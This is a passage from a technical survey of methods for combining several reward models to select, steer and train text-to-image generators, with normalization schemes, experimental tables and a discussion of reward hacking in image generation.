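Every rule beats the average single model, and the best and worst rules are only 1.1 to 2.4 points apart. The cautious rules beat the mean only for summaries with the smallest reward models.

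Coste and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the minimum and the variance penalty when labels were noisy. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* also uses the minimum, on the grounds that it handles uncertainty from limited training data better and is simpler to implement. The results may differ because Coste and colleagues' largest pools were nearly 200 times as large, which gave the search far more chances to find an answer that one member overrated.

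In these studies, all members of an ensemble had the same architecture and training data, so their scores were similar in scale. When models differ in both, as ImageReward and PickScore do, the choice of normalization may matter more than the choice between a mean and a cautious rule, as the reversal for the apple and the deer suggests.

### Normalizing before or after the sum

Reinforcement learning as in *Flow-GRPO* already normalizes rewards within each group of pictures. With several rewards, a developer can add them first and normalize the sum, or normalize each reward and then add. For n rewards, the two versions are

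sum first: A(x) = (Σ r_j(x) − mean of Σ r_j) / (standard deviation of Σ r_j)

each reward first: A(x) = Σ (r_j(x) − mean of r_j) / (standard deviation of r_j)

Normalizing the sum doesn't correct for the rewards' different scales, because the reward with the widest spread has already determined the order. The following example uses invented scores for three pictures.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
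| ImageReward | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| PickScore | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.205 |
| Sum first | **0.99** | 0.02 | −1.01 |
| Each reward first | 0.62 | **1.13** | −1.76 |

Under the first version, training pushes the generator mainly towards A and barely pushes it towards or away from B. Under the second, training pushes hardest towards B, because PickScore rates B clearly above the others and ImageReward places it in the middle.

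*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason to normalize each reward before adding them, which applies even when the scales match. Suppose two outputs are each scored by two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first output fails both checks. If the second output passes one check, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. Normalizing the totals gives −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so the second output gets no extra credit for passing the second check. Normalizing each reward before adding them gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. A final step normalizes over the whole batch so that the numbers don't grow as developers add rewards.

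The paper also claims an advantage for groups in which all totals are equal, such as three outputs with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one check and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Normalizing the sum gives every output a score of zero. But normalizing each reward first also gives zero if the weights are equal, because the two sets of normalized scores cancel. The method distinguishes such outputs only with unequal weights or more rewards.

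Separate normalization also changes the weights in a way the developer may not intend. If 15 of 16 pictures pass a check, the normalized score is −3.75 for the one that fails and 0.25 for each of the others. If half pass, the scores are about −0.97 and 0.97. Rare failures and rare successes therefore count for much more. When a continuous scorer rates pictures that hardly differ in the quality it measures, dividing by the very small spread can amplify noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the one for each prompt. It still divides by a standard deviation because otherwise the size of the training steps would depend on the scale of the reward.

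The experiments in *GDPO* cover only language tasks. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools, normalizing each reward before combining them raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. The gains on mathematics and programming were less uniform. The paper also shows that weights can have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn. Cutting the weight of a reward for short answers from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran too long, but a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

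Image researchers have adopted similar schemes. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) normalizes the scores for colour, lettering and PickScore separately, then tests whether to divide their weighted sum by the number of rewards. The division can't change which picture ranks first, but all three results were better without it, with one rising from 0.952 to 0.984. Dividing by three makes the training signal smaller, so some of the gain may come from larger training steps. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* normalizes each reward over the current batch and gives each a weight of 1, alongside gates and vetoes.

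*PromptRL* (2026) assigns each training prompt to a single reward instead of summing the rewards, and normalizes only among pictures scored by that reward. This leaves no weights to tune, although the share of prompts assigned to each reward still acts as a weight. *PaCo-RL* (2025) keeps the sum but replaces any reward R that fluctuates too much with log(1 + R). This preserves the order of pictures under that reward but can change their order under the sum, which is how it stops one reward from dominating.

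### TextNorm and contrasting prompts

Dividing by a spread requires scores for other pictures. Kim and colleagues instead compare a picture's score for its own prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts. Their method, TextNorm, puts these scores through a softmax, a function that turns a set of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Let p₀ be the prompt, p₁ to p_m the contrasting prompts, and r(p, x) the score of picture x for prompt p:

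t(x) = exp(r(p₀, x)/T) / [exp(r(p₀, x)/T) + Σ exp(r(p_i, x)/T)], with the sum over i = 1 to m

The temperature T controls how strongly small differences count. A score near 1 means that the scorer matches the picture with its own prompt much better than with the alternatives. For simple prompts, fixed rules can supply the alternatives, for example by changing "three deer" to "two deer" or "four deer". For complex prompts, the team used GPT-4, with examples based on mistakes that generators often make.

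The paper gives scores for two pictures generated from the prompt "a deer and an orange" to illustrate cases where another scorer matches human judgment better than PickScore. The last row applies the formula with assumed temperatures of 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for PickScore.

| Prompt | Picture 1, ImageReward | Picture 1, PickScore | Picture 2, ImageReward | Picture 2, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
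| a deer and an orange | 1.750 | 0.232 | 0.377 | 0.228 |
| a deer | −0.028 | 0.207 | 1.097 | 0.220 |
| a deer and two oranges | 0.867 | 0.236 | −0.906 | 0.222 |
| a deer-like orange | 1.454 | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| an orange-like deer | 1.023 | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| Softmax share of the first prompt | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Five equal scores would each give a share of 0.20, so ImageReward's share for picture 2 doesn't indicate a particularly good match with its prompt. ImageReward scores that picture much higher for "a deer" alone. Both scorers' shares lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in their original scales no longer makes ImageReward dominate the average. The average share is 0.33 for picture 1 and 0.26 for picture 2.

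The softmax also cancels any amount that a scorer adds to a picture's score regardless of the prompt. If vivid colours raise a picture's score by 0.5 for every prompt, the picture's share stays the same, so TextNorm can remove a bias that averaging would leave in place. But the softmax doesn't cancel an offset that differs between prompts, so a preference reward with different offsets for "a deer" and "a deer and an orange" can still distort the share.

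Kim and colleagues combined the normalized scores of ImageReward and PickScore. They used the mean for the composition prompts of their benchmark, TIA2, and the variance penalty for the counting and general prompts. With two scores between 0 and 1, neither can be more than 0.5 from the mean, so for λ up to 1, raising one of a picture's scores never lowers its combined score. The table compares this ensemble with the better of the two scorers on each measure.

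| Prompt set | AUROC, better scorer | AUROC, TextNorm ensemble | Precision in top five, better scorer | Precision in top five, TextNorm ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.761 | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Counting | 0.731 | 0.807 | 0.711 | 0.877 |
| Composition | 0.785 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.944 |

The improvement is largest on counting, where the likely mistakes are easy to list. Averaging the paper's figures for individual counting prompts shows where the improvement comes from.

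| Objects requested | PickScore | TextNorm ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The ensemble's gain comes entirely from prompts for three or more objects. On prompts for one object, it does worse than PickScore alone. On the prompt for one automobile, ImageReward orders 94% of the good–bad pairs correctly and PickScore 100%, but the ensemble gets only 8% right. That prompt probably has one picture with the minority label, so the 8% is very noisy, but it shows that normalization can reverse an order that both scorers agree on.

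An ablation adds parts of the method one at a time, which separates some of the causes. It reports the average AUROC over all the benchmark's prompts.

| Scorer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore, normalized with random prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore, normalized with contrasting prompts | 0.780 |
| ImageReward and PickScore, both normalized with contrasting prompts | 0.822 |

The choice of contrasting prompts matters because unrelated prompts usually get low scores for every picture, so they can't help distinguish a picture of three deer from one of four. Contrasting prompts add 0.016 to PickScore's result, and including ImageReward adds another 0.042.

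The ablation doesn't include an ensemble without TextNorm, so we can't tell from it whether the ensemble needs the contrasting prompts. Over the whole benchmark, ImageReward's AUROC averages 0.740. A rough calculation, assuming normally distributed scores and equal spread for both scorers, gives a plain average of ImageReward and PickScore an AUROC of about 0.83 if their errors are independent and 0.78 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average would match TextNorm's 0.822 at a correlation of about 0.1. For five objects, though, both scorers have an AUROC of 0.58, and averaging them would give only 0.61 even with independent errors, far below TextNorm's 0.78, so the contrasting prompts probably account for most of TextNorm's advantage there.

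Kim and colleagues also had people judge pictures chosen or generated with the TextNorm ensemble. For best-of-N, they drew 16, 64 or 256 candidates from Stable Diffusion 2.1 for each of 90 prompts and compared the top four. People preferred TextNorm's pictures for matching the prompt two to three times as often as they preferred those selected by ImageReward or PickScore. Image quality was similar or slightly worse.

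Two experiments fine-tuned the generator on 30 of those prompts, one with supervised learning on the 10 highest-scoring of 100 pictures per prompt and the other with reinforcement learning. Three annotators compared 60 sets of four pictures from the generator fine-tuned on TextNorm with sets from the original generator and from generators fine-tuned on ImageReward or PickScore. After supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm had about twice as many wins on matching the prompt, and its image quality was comparable or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, its lead on matching the prompt was larger, but image quality declined.

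Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because they tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly concerned how well the image matched the prompt. The softmax may also have contributed, since it cancels credit for general attractiveness along with any bias towards vivid colours. Under strong optimization, the pictures could then become less attractive with little effect on the score.

All of these results come from prompts in TIA2, the benchmark on which the team had also tuned the temperature and the variance penalty. The team describes this tuning as light but did not test the final settings on separate prompts. It also used each reward model to help decide when to stop fine-tuning, keeping the earliest version whose pictures most often outscored the original generator's. The human evaluation therefore compares whole training procedures, in which a better scorer improves both the training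 signal and the choice of stopping point.

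## Using several reward models to choose or steer an image

A developer can apply a combined score from several reward models to finished images and keep the highest-scoring one, or use the score's gradient to change the noise that the generator starts from. In most published experiments, using several reward models gives slightly better results than using the best one alone, but few of those experiments isolate the effect of combining them.

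### How several scores reach one image

Best-of-N with k reward models generates N images, scores each one with all k models and keeps the image with the highest combined score. With five images and four reward models, this takes five generations and 20 scorings. Because best-of-N doesn't need gradients, it can also use scores from object detectors and combine scores with rules such as averaging ranks.

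Noise optimization needs a gradient from every reward. At each step, the program works out how a small change in each pixel would affect each score, then traces that effect back through the generator to the noise. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the update with weights w_j is

ε ← ε + η Σ w_j ∇r_j

where η is the step size and ∇r_j is the gradient of score j with respect to the noise ε. A constant has a gradient of zero, so the arbitrary constants left by preference training drop out. Differences in scale remain.

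Suppose the noise consists of only two numbers, and the gradients are (40, 0) for VQAScore and (−1, 2) for HPS. A small step along their sum, (39, 2), raises VQAScore but lowers HPS, since −1 · 39 + 2 · 2 = −35. If the program first scales both gradients to length 1, they become (1, 0) and (−0.45, 0.89), and a small step along their sum raises both scores. With two gradients of equal length, a small enough step never lowers either score, because the sum is never more than 90 degrees from either gradient. With three or more, a step along the sum can still lower one score if the other gradients outweigh that scorer's gradient.

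Noise optimization can find images that random draws would almost never produce, including images that a reward model overrates. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that noise optimization is therefore more prone to reward hacking than best-of-N, which only chooses among the generator's ordinary output. In one example, an existing method optimized a beauty score for the prompt "fly" and produced a highly rated image that no longer showed a fly. When the reward was darkness, the images turned almost black, and one lost the white cat in its prompt. Both rewards ignore the prompt, so they are easier to exploit than a scorer that considers it, such as ImageReward.

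A common precaution is to keep the noise typical of random noise. Eyring and colleagues add a term to the objective that depends on the length of the noise vector, ‖ε‖:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log ‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

Here d is the number of values in the noise. The term is largest when ‖ε‖ = √(d − 1), which is 100 for noise with 10,001 values. It limits the length of the noise but not its direction, and two noise vectors of the same length can produce entirely different images. Zhai and colleagues prove that even noise close to the original can lead to a very different distribution of images. Their method penalizes drift in the images, and in a human study it beat the earlier optimizer in 80% of direct comparisons. A developer could combine this method with an ensemble, which makes the score harder to exploit.

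### ReNO and its four rewards

ReNO was the first widely used method to steer noise with several reward models. Eyring and colleagues used a weighted sum of ImageReward (weight 1), CLIP (1), a later version of HPSv2 (5) and PickScore (0.05). PickScore's weight is small because its scores here run from about 20 to 30, a hundred times the values in the earlier tables. After up to 50 steps, ReNO returns the image with the highest combined score from the whole run.

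Multiplying each reward model's weight by the usual range of its scores gives 4 for ImageReward, 1 each for HPSv2 and CLIP, and 0.5 for PickScore, so ImageReward contributes about 62% of the total range.

The team tried all 15 combinations of the four rewards with SD-Turbo, a one-step generator. The table shows the average of the benchmark results for colour, shape and texture, and a separate measure of beauty that does not depend on the prompt.

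| Rewards in the sum | Colour, shape and texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.522 | 5.65 |
| PickScore | 0.588 | 5.71 |
| CLIP | 0.625 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.625 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.705 | 5.61 |
| PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2 | 0.650 | 5.73 |
| ImageReward and HPSv2 | 0.715 | 5.69 |
| All four | **0.718** | 5.70 |

ImageReward alone achieves about 94% of the improvement that all four scorers achieve together. Every combination of ImageReward with other scorers scores between 0.713 and 0.718, while no combination without it exceeds 0.650. PickScore and HPSv2 mainly improve appearance, but adding CLIP to any combination lowers the aesthetic score. The full ensemble raises the aesthetic score, while ImageReward alone slightly lowers it.

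The weights let ImageReward dominate the sum, which partly explains why the other rewards add so little to faithfulness. The benchmark may also favour ImageReward. It measures colour, shape and texture with B-VQA, which uses a version of BLIP to answer questions about the image. ImageReward also builds on BLIP, so the two could share some errors.

The ensemble's advantage over a weak scorer is much clearer. On a subset of 150 prompts, optimizing CLIP alone raised the CLIP score from 0.362 to 0.483, while optimizing all four rewards raised it only to 0.437. But the result for colour rose from 60.4% to 82.1% with all four rewards and only to 70.1% with CLIP alone. Some of the extra gain in CLIP score evidently had little to do with getting the colours right.

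Eyring and colleagues also left out each reward in turn and checked whether optimizing the other three still raised it. With SD-Turbo, the omitted score rose for 80% of images when it was CLIP, 90% for ImageReward, 91% for PickScore and 95% for HPSv2. Most of the improvement therefore wasn't specific to the rewards being optimized. But CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 all use the same network design, so errors they share could also raise an omitted score.

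In a user study, SD-Turbo with ReNO won 77% of comparisons against SD-Turbo alone. The study didn't test ReNO with a single reward model, so it supports the method as a whole but can't show whether people would notice the benefit of the extra reward models.

### How CARINOX chooses and balances its scorers

Kasaei and colleagues chose the rewards for CARINOX using correlations they had measured earlier between 12 scorers and human ratings. They counted how often each scorer ranked among the top three across eight categories of compositional prompt. ImageReward and VQAScore did so in six categories, HPS and DA Score in four, and TIFA in three. They combined the first four into the ensemble. This rule favours accurate scorers but doesn't account for whether they make the same mistakes.

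All four rewards have a weight of 1, and the program clips each gradient to a maximum length of 0.01 before adding the gradients together. Without clipping, VQAScore would dominate the sum. At the first step, the average gradient lengths are 39.1 for VQAScore, 11.5 for ImageReward, 6.3 for DA Score and 2.4 for HPS. VQAScore accounts for about two thirds of the total at that point and 84% by step 50. In the team's examples without separate clipping, animals looked waxy and fruit had unnatural colours.

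Even the smallest of these average lengths, 0.16 for DA Score at step 50, is 16 times the limit, so clipping must shorten most gradients to the same length. The scorers should therefore have roughly equal influence on the direction of each step.

The full method runs this optimization from five random starts and keeps the image with the highest sum of scores. Clipping doesn't affect that choice, and the paper doesn't describe rescaling the scores for it. ImageReward scores mostly lie between −2 and 2, DA Score and VQAScore between 0 and 1, and HPS scores usually vary by about 0.2. So HPS has much less influence when CARINOX selects an image than when it steers one.

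An appendix tests weights that vary by prompt category. Each scorer's weight is proportional to its correlation with human ratings in that category, and the four weights add up to 4. For colour, the published correlations give weights of about 0.39 for HPS, 1.03 for ImageReward, 1.37 for DA Score and 1.21 for VQAScore.

The new weights changed the average benchmark score from 0.554 to 0.560 on SD-Turbo and, on two other one-step generators, from 0.555 to 0.554 (SDXL-Turbo) and from 0.556 to 0.558 (PixArt-α DMD). These changes are tiny, even though the program used the benchmark's own category labels, which a developer wouldn't have for ordinary prompts. The weights could hardly matter in some categories, such as texture, where all four lie between 0.87 and 1.07.

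### One reward against four in noise optimization

Kasaei and colleagues ran their optimizer on SD-Turbo with each reward alone and with all four, using one random start.

| Demand | Original | HPS | ImageReward | DA Score | VQAScore | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 | **0.86** | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Shape | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.63 | **0.81** | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Texture | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.67 | **0.80** |
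| 2D position | 0.17 | **0.27** | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3D position | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Counting | 0.49 | **0.61** | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Non-spatial relation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.33** |
| Complex | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.40 | **0.49** |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 | **0.55** |

The ensemble has the highest average but leads in only three categories. Its main strength is that it has no serious weakness, unlike DA Score, which leads on colour and shape but barely improves 3D position. Using the best single scorer for each category would give an average of about 0.56, compared with the ensemble's 0.55. However, this comparison favours the single scorers because the same results were used to choose and evaluate them. A developer would also need to know each prompt's category to pick a scorer, which isn't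 necessary with the ensemble.

A scorer's correlation with human ratings doesn't predict how well it steers noise. Of the four scorers, VQAScore has the highest average correlation but gives the smallest improvement here. On complex prompts, where its correlation is 0.64, optimizing for it alone lowered the result from 0.41 to 0.40. Its gradients may be less useful than its rankings, though the experiment doesn't test this.

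DA Score's large gains may partly reflect how the benchmark works. DA Score and B-VQA use similar questions, so an image that satisfies one is likely to satisfy the other. DA Score raised the result for shape from 0.44 to 0.81, the largest increase in the table, although its correlation with human ratings of shape is only 0.46.

### One scorer against four in best-of-N

CARINX, a version of the method without noise optimization, tests the ensemble more directly. It selects the image with the highest sum of the four scores from several ordinary images. Kasaei and colleagues compare it with ImageSelect, a best-of-N method from Karthik and colleagues (2023) that uses ImageReward in their analysis. The last two columns show the average gain from using four scorers instead of one.

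| Generator | No selection | ImageReward alone | Four scorers | Gain on colour, shape and texture | Gain on the other five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.468 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.410 | 0.472 | 0.498 | 0.048 | 0.011 |
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.436 | 0.052 | 0.012 |

Four scorers increase the benefit of selection by 40% to 50%, and they beat ImageReward alone in 22 of the 24 combinations of generator and category. About three quarters of the total gain comes from colour, shape and texture, the categories that B-VQA judges. A real improvement in those categories is plausible, because DA Score and VQAScore correlate better with human ratings of colour than ImageReward does. But DA Score resembles B-VQA, which probably inflates the measured gain.

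The same comparison on HRS, a benchmark that covers creativity, style, size and written text, is a more independent test because the team didn't use HRS to choose the scorers. Four scorers did better there in all 12 combinations of generator and category, but the average gains were about half as large, between 0.012 and 0.014.

A larger pool of candidates could produce the same pattern, so the comparison is fair only if both methods chose from the same number of images. The paper sets N to 5 for CARINOX but doesn't state how many candidates ImageSelect had. Eyring and colleagues also ran ImageSelect on SD-Turbo, and their results suggest that such details affect the comparison. On the six categories that the two papers share, ImageSelect improved the average by 0.086 in their test and by 0.067 in Kasaei and colleagues' test. The four scorers improved it by 0.096. Their lead over a single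 scorer is 0.011 using Eyring and colleagues' result and 0.029 using Kasaei and colleagues', though the first figure is only approximate because it compares improvements across two evaluations.

The ensemble was a plain sum of four scores, and ImageReward's still had the widest range, so the four did not count equally. The test therefore shows more about what happens when the other three scorers adjust ImageReward's choice than about what an equal average of the four would do.

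### Human ratings and equal computation

Kasaei and colleagues had seven students rate, from 0 to 3, images made for 200 prompts. The students didn't know which method had produced each image. The table gives the average ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Method | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ReNO | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| CARINOX's rewards, one start | 0.67 | 0.74 |
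| CARINOX's rewards, five starts | **0.75** | **0.79** |

These ratings avoid the problem of an automatic judge that resembles one of the rewards. But ReNO also combines four rewards, so its comparison with CARINOX is between two ensembles, and the study doesn't include a method with only one reward. The two methods differ in their weights, clipping and step size as well as their scorers, and ReNO also uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of rewards.

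Using five starts instead of one means generating 250 images instead of 50. On the automatic benchmark with SD-Turbo, two starts of 25 steps each scored 0.551, slightly below the 0.554 for one start of 50 steps, while five starts of 50 steps each scored 0.573. The other two generators showed the same pattern, so the gain from multiple starts seems to come from the extra computation. On an H100 graphics processor, the full method with SD-Turbo took 60 seconds and 33 gigabytes of memory per image, compared with 20 seconds and 15 gigabytes for ReNO.

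The case for the new reward set is weaker on GenEval, which uses an object detector. With one start, CARINOX's rewards tied with ReNO at 0.62 on SD-Turbo and 0.65 on SDXL-Turbo. On SD-Turbo, they were better at putting colours on the right objects (0.40 vs. 0.33) but worse at counting (0.53 vs. 0.60), which is consistent with an ensemble that includes a scorer focused on attributes. With five starts, CARINOX scored 0.65 on SD-Turbo and 0.68 on SDXL-Turbo.

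### When adding HPS lowered the result

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *TTS-VAR*, tested reward models on a different type of generator, Infinity, which builds an image in 13 stages, from a coarse layout to fine detail, and cannot revise earlier stages. Their method starts with many candidates and gradually reduces their number. In the early stages, it keeps candidates with different layouts. At two later stages, it draws the survivors at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reward of the unfinished image. They set λ to 10, which strongly favours the highest scores.

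The table gives GenEval results for different rewards. N is the number of finished images and determines the size of the candidate pool at each stage. The first row shows ordinary best-of-N with ImageReward.

| Reward used during generation | N = 2 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary best-of-N) | 0.709 | 0.724 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.697 | 0.684 |
| HPS | 0.714 | 0.726 |
| ImageReward | **0.740** | **0.744** |
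| Average of HPS and ImageReward | 0.724 | 0.741 |

Averaging ImageReward with HPS gave a lower score than ImageReward alone at both N = 2 and N = 4. The simplest explanation is that HPS was too weak to be given equal weight. HPS alone barely improved on ordinary best-of-N, while ImageReward alone improved on it by 0.032 at N = 2 and 0.019 at N = 4. The average scored between the two, as the variance formula predicts when one model is much less accurate and their errors are correlated.

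The way the team combined the scores may also explain the result. They first applied a softmax to each model's scores because the two models have different ranges. HPS scores for images of the same prompt often differ by only a few hundredths, so the softmax makes them nearly equal. HPS then barely affects the ranking but makes the selection less decisive.

Suppose ImageReward scores one candidate 0.5 higher than another, and HPS scores them equally. With ImageReward alone and λ = 10, the higher-scoring candidate is about 148 times as likely to survive. After the softmax, ImageReward's shares are 0.62 and 0.38. Averaging them with 0.50 and 0.50 from HPS gives 0.56 and 0.44. The higher-scoring candidate is then only 1.3 times as likely to survive if the program uses these averages directly as probabilities, or 3.4 times as likely if it applies exp(λr) to them.

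Two results from the paper support this explanation. ImageReward alone with λ = 1, which makes the selection much softer, scored 0.722 at N = 2 and 0.742 at N = 4, almost exactly the same as the average. The finished images from the average also had lower HPS scores than those from either ImageReward or HPS alone, at both sizes. If HPS had been steering the selection, the HPS scores should have been higher.

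The differences are also small for a test of this size. The average scores 0.017 below ImageReward at N = 2 and 0.002 below it at N = 4. GenEval has about 550 prompts, and with four images for each, the difference between two independent results near 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.013. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore only weak evidence that HPS would hurt an ensemble that put both scorers on a common scale and kept the selection equally strict.

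Their results do show how much the size of the pool can matter. Ordinary best-of-N with ImageReward scored 0.709 on GenEval with two candidates, 0.724 with four and 0.736 with eight. Each doubling added between 0.012 and 0.016, about half the gain from using four scorers instead of one in the CARINX comparison. The benchmarks differ, but if ImageSelect had fewer candidates than CARINX, that alone could explain a good part of the ensemble's apparent advantage.

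## Training an image generator on several rewards

Training applies a combined score over hundreds or thousands of updates, so it has many more chances than best-of-N or noise optimization to exploit the reward models' errors. In the published experiments, combining rewards limits this exploitation but does little about defects that none of the models penalize.

### From scores to updates

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, trained a generator on the average of up to four rewards. Their generator, Janus-Pro-7B, is a multimodal language model. It first writes a short plan of the picture, then draws the picture as a sequence of patches, choosing each one from a fixed vocabulary as if it were a word. For every prompt it made eight pictures. The training program averaged the reward models' scores for each picture and standardized the eight results within the group, as in *Flow-GRPO*,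 which gave picture i a standardized score A_i. It then adjusted the generator to increase the following quantity, averaged over all the words and patches in the group:

min(ρA_i, clip(ρ)A_i)

Here ρ is the probability of a word or patch under the adjusted generator divided by its probability before the update, and clip(ρ) is ρ limited to a narrow band around 1. If A_i is positive, making the picture's patches more likely increases the quantity only until ρ reaches the top of the band. A separate term penalizes distance from the original generator. Training took 1,600 steps.

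The band limits each update but not the total change, whereas best-of-N has a fixed limit. Suppose one in 10,000 of a generator's pictures has a flaw that the reward model overrates. Best-of-16 can return a flawed picture only if at least one of the 16 draws has the flaw, which happens at most 16 times in 10,000. During training, if each update raised the odds of the flaw by just 1%, 1,600 updates would multiply the odds by about 8 million, and nearly every picture would have it. The penalty for moving away from the original generator slows this growth but doesn't rule it out.

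Standardizing the scores adds to the pressure because it magnifies small differences between them. Once all eight pictures match the prompt, those differences come largely from other features, such as lighting, and from scoring errors.

### Rewards and combinations in T2I-R1

Jiang and colleagues chose four rewards that measure different things. HPSv2, which the paper calls HPS, is a preference reward. Grounding DINO, the object detector, gives credit for each requested object it finds. If the prompt specifies a number, it gives credit only for an exact count, and if the prompt specifies a position, 60% of the score depends on the position. GIT, an older model for answering questions about images, answers a question about each object and its attribute, such as "a red dog?", and the reward is its average probability of "yes". The fourth, which the paper calls an output reward model (ORM),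 is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the whole prompt.

The table shows results on T2I-CompBench, an earlier version of the benchmark by Huang and colleagues. The third column is the average of its six categories. For the last column, eight graduate students ranked four pictures for the same prompt by visual appeal alone, and first place earned 3 points and last place none.

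| Rewards in training | Colour, shape and texture | Position | All six categories | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.494 | 0.206 | 0.392 | |
| HPSv2 | 0.716 | 0.238 | 0.513 | |
| Detector | 0.635 | 0.304 | 0.485 | |
| GIT | 0.717 | 0.297 | 0.527 | 0.22 |
| ORM | 0.682 | 0.330 | 0.514 | 1.78 |
| HPSv2 and detector | **0.724** | 0.319 | **0.533** | 1.94 |
| HPSv2, detector and GIT | 0.708 | **0.338** | 0.528 | **2.06** |
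| All four | 0.675 | 0.280 | 0.501 | |

On the benchmark, the best combination of rewards beats the best single reward by only 0.006, and combining all four does worse than using HPSv2, GIT or ORM alone. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that Jiang and colleagues average the raw scores. ORM tends to give scores near 0 or 1, so it can outweigh HPSv2, which has a much narrower range.

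The differences between the rewards are much clearer in the students' rankings. Among the generators trained on a single reward, the one trained on GIT scored best on the benchmark, but it averaged 0.22 points for appeal. Every place above last earns at least one point, so its pictures must have come last in at least 78% of the rankings. The benchmark did not show this, probably in part because it scores colour, shape and texture with B-VQA, which uses the same kind of question as GIT. Adding HPSv2 and the detector to GIT hardly changed the benchmark average, but it moved the pictures from last place to first.

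Both combinations in the ranking include HPSv2, and neither single reward does. The students didn't rank pictures from a generator trained on HPSv2 alone, so their verdict may show only that training needs some reward for appearance. The lead over the other single reward is also modest, at 2.06 to 1.78. (The main table gives the 1.78 to ORM, but the appendix names the detector instead.)

Jiang and colleagues chose the combination of three rewards for their final model. Training raised its score on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, from 0.35 to 0.54. Much of this gain came from the written plan. A version trained to draw without one scored 0.35 on WISE's cultural prompts, compared with 0.56 for the full model. Its pictures were also less varied, as measured by the Vendi score, which roughly counts the clearly different pictures in a set. For ten pictures from one prompt,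 the score fell from 7.0 to 6.3 after training without the plan and rose to 8.2 after training with it, so using several rewards was evidently not enough by itself to preserve variety.

### What each reward did to the generator

Hong and colleagues used the same training prompts to study how reward hacking develops. They trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with HPSv2, the detector or ORM as the only reward, and with HPSv2 and the detector combined. During training they tracked several scores that the generator wasn't being trained on.

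Training on a single reward mostly improved the scores most closely related to it. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPSv2 and two measures of visual quality. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt, and soon after step 1,200 its metrics began to collapse. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent improvement under any reward. Training on the detector or ORM also produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism, while training on HPSv2 produced intense colours.

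Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains across both groups of scores. On WISE, where GPT-4o judges the pictures, the combination reached 0.379, compared with 0.359 for HPSv2 alone, 0.329 for the detector alone and 0.278 for the original generator. But the pictures were still over-saturated, and every setting produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

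The same experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version gives stronger evidence for combining the two rewards. HPSv2 alone lowered the WISE score from 0.469 to 0.451. GPT-4o rated the pictures more attractive but less realistic and less consistent with the prompt, as happens in reward hacking. The detector alone left the score at 0.469, but the two together raised it to 0.516. Each reward may have penalized shortcuts that the other allowed, such as vivid scenes with misplaced objects or correct objects in unattractive pictures.

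### Defects that the scorers missed together

Distorted objects appeared under every reward, so Hong and colleagues tested whether the scorers could detect them. They used their 202 human-labelled pairs, each with one clean and one defective picture. Accuracy counts a tie as half right. Aesthetic Score, MANIQA and DeQA rate image quality without using the prompt.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tied | Defective picture higher | Accuracy |
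|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
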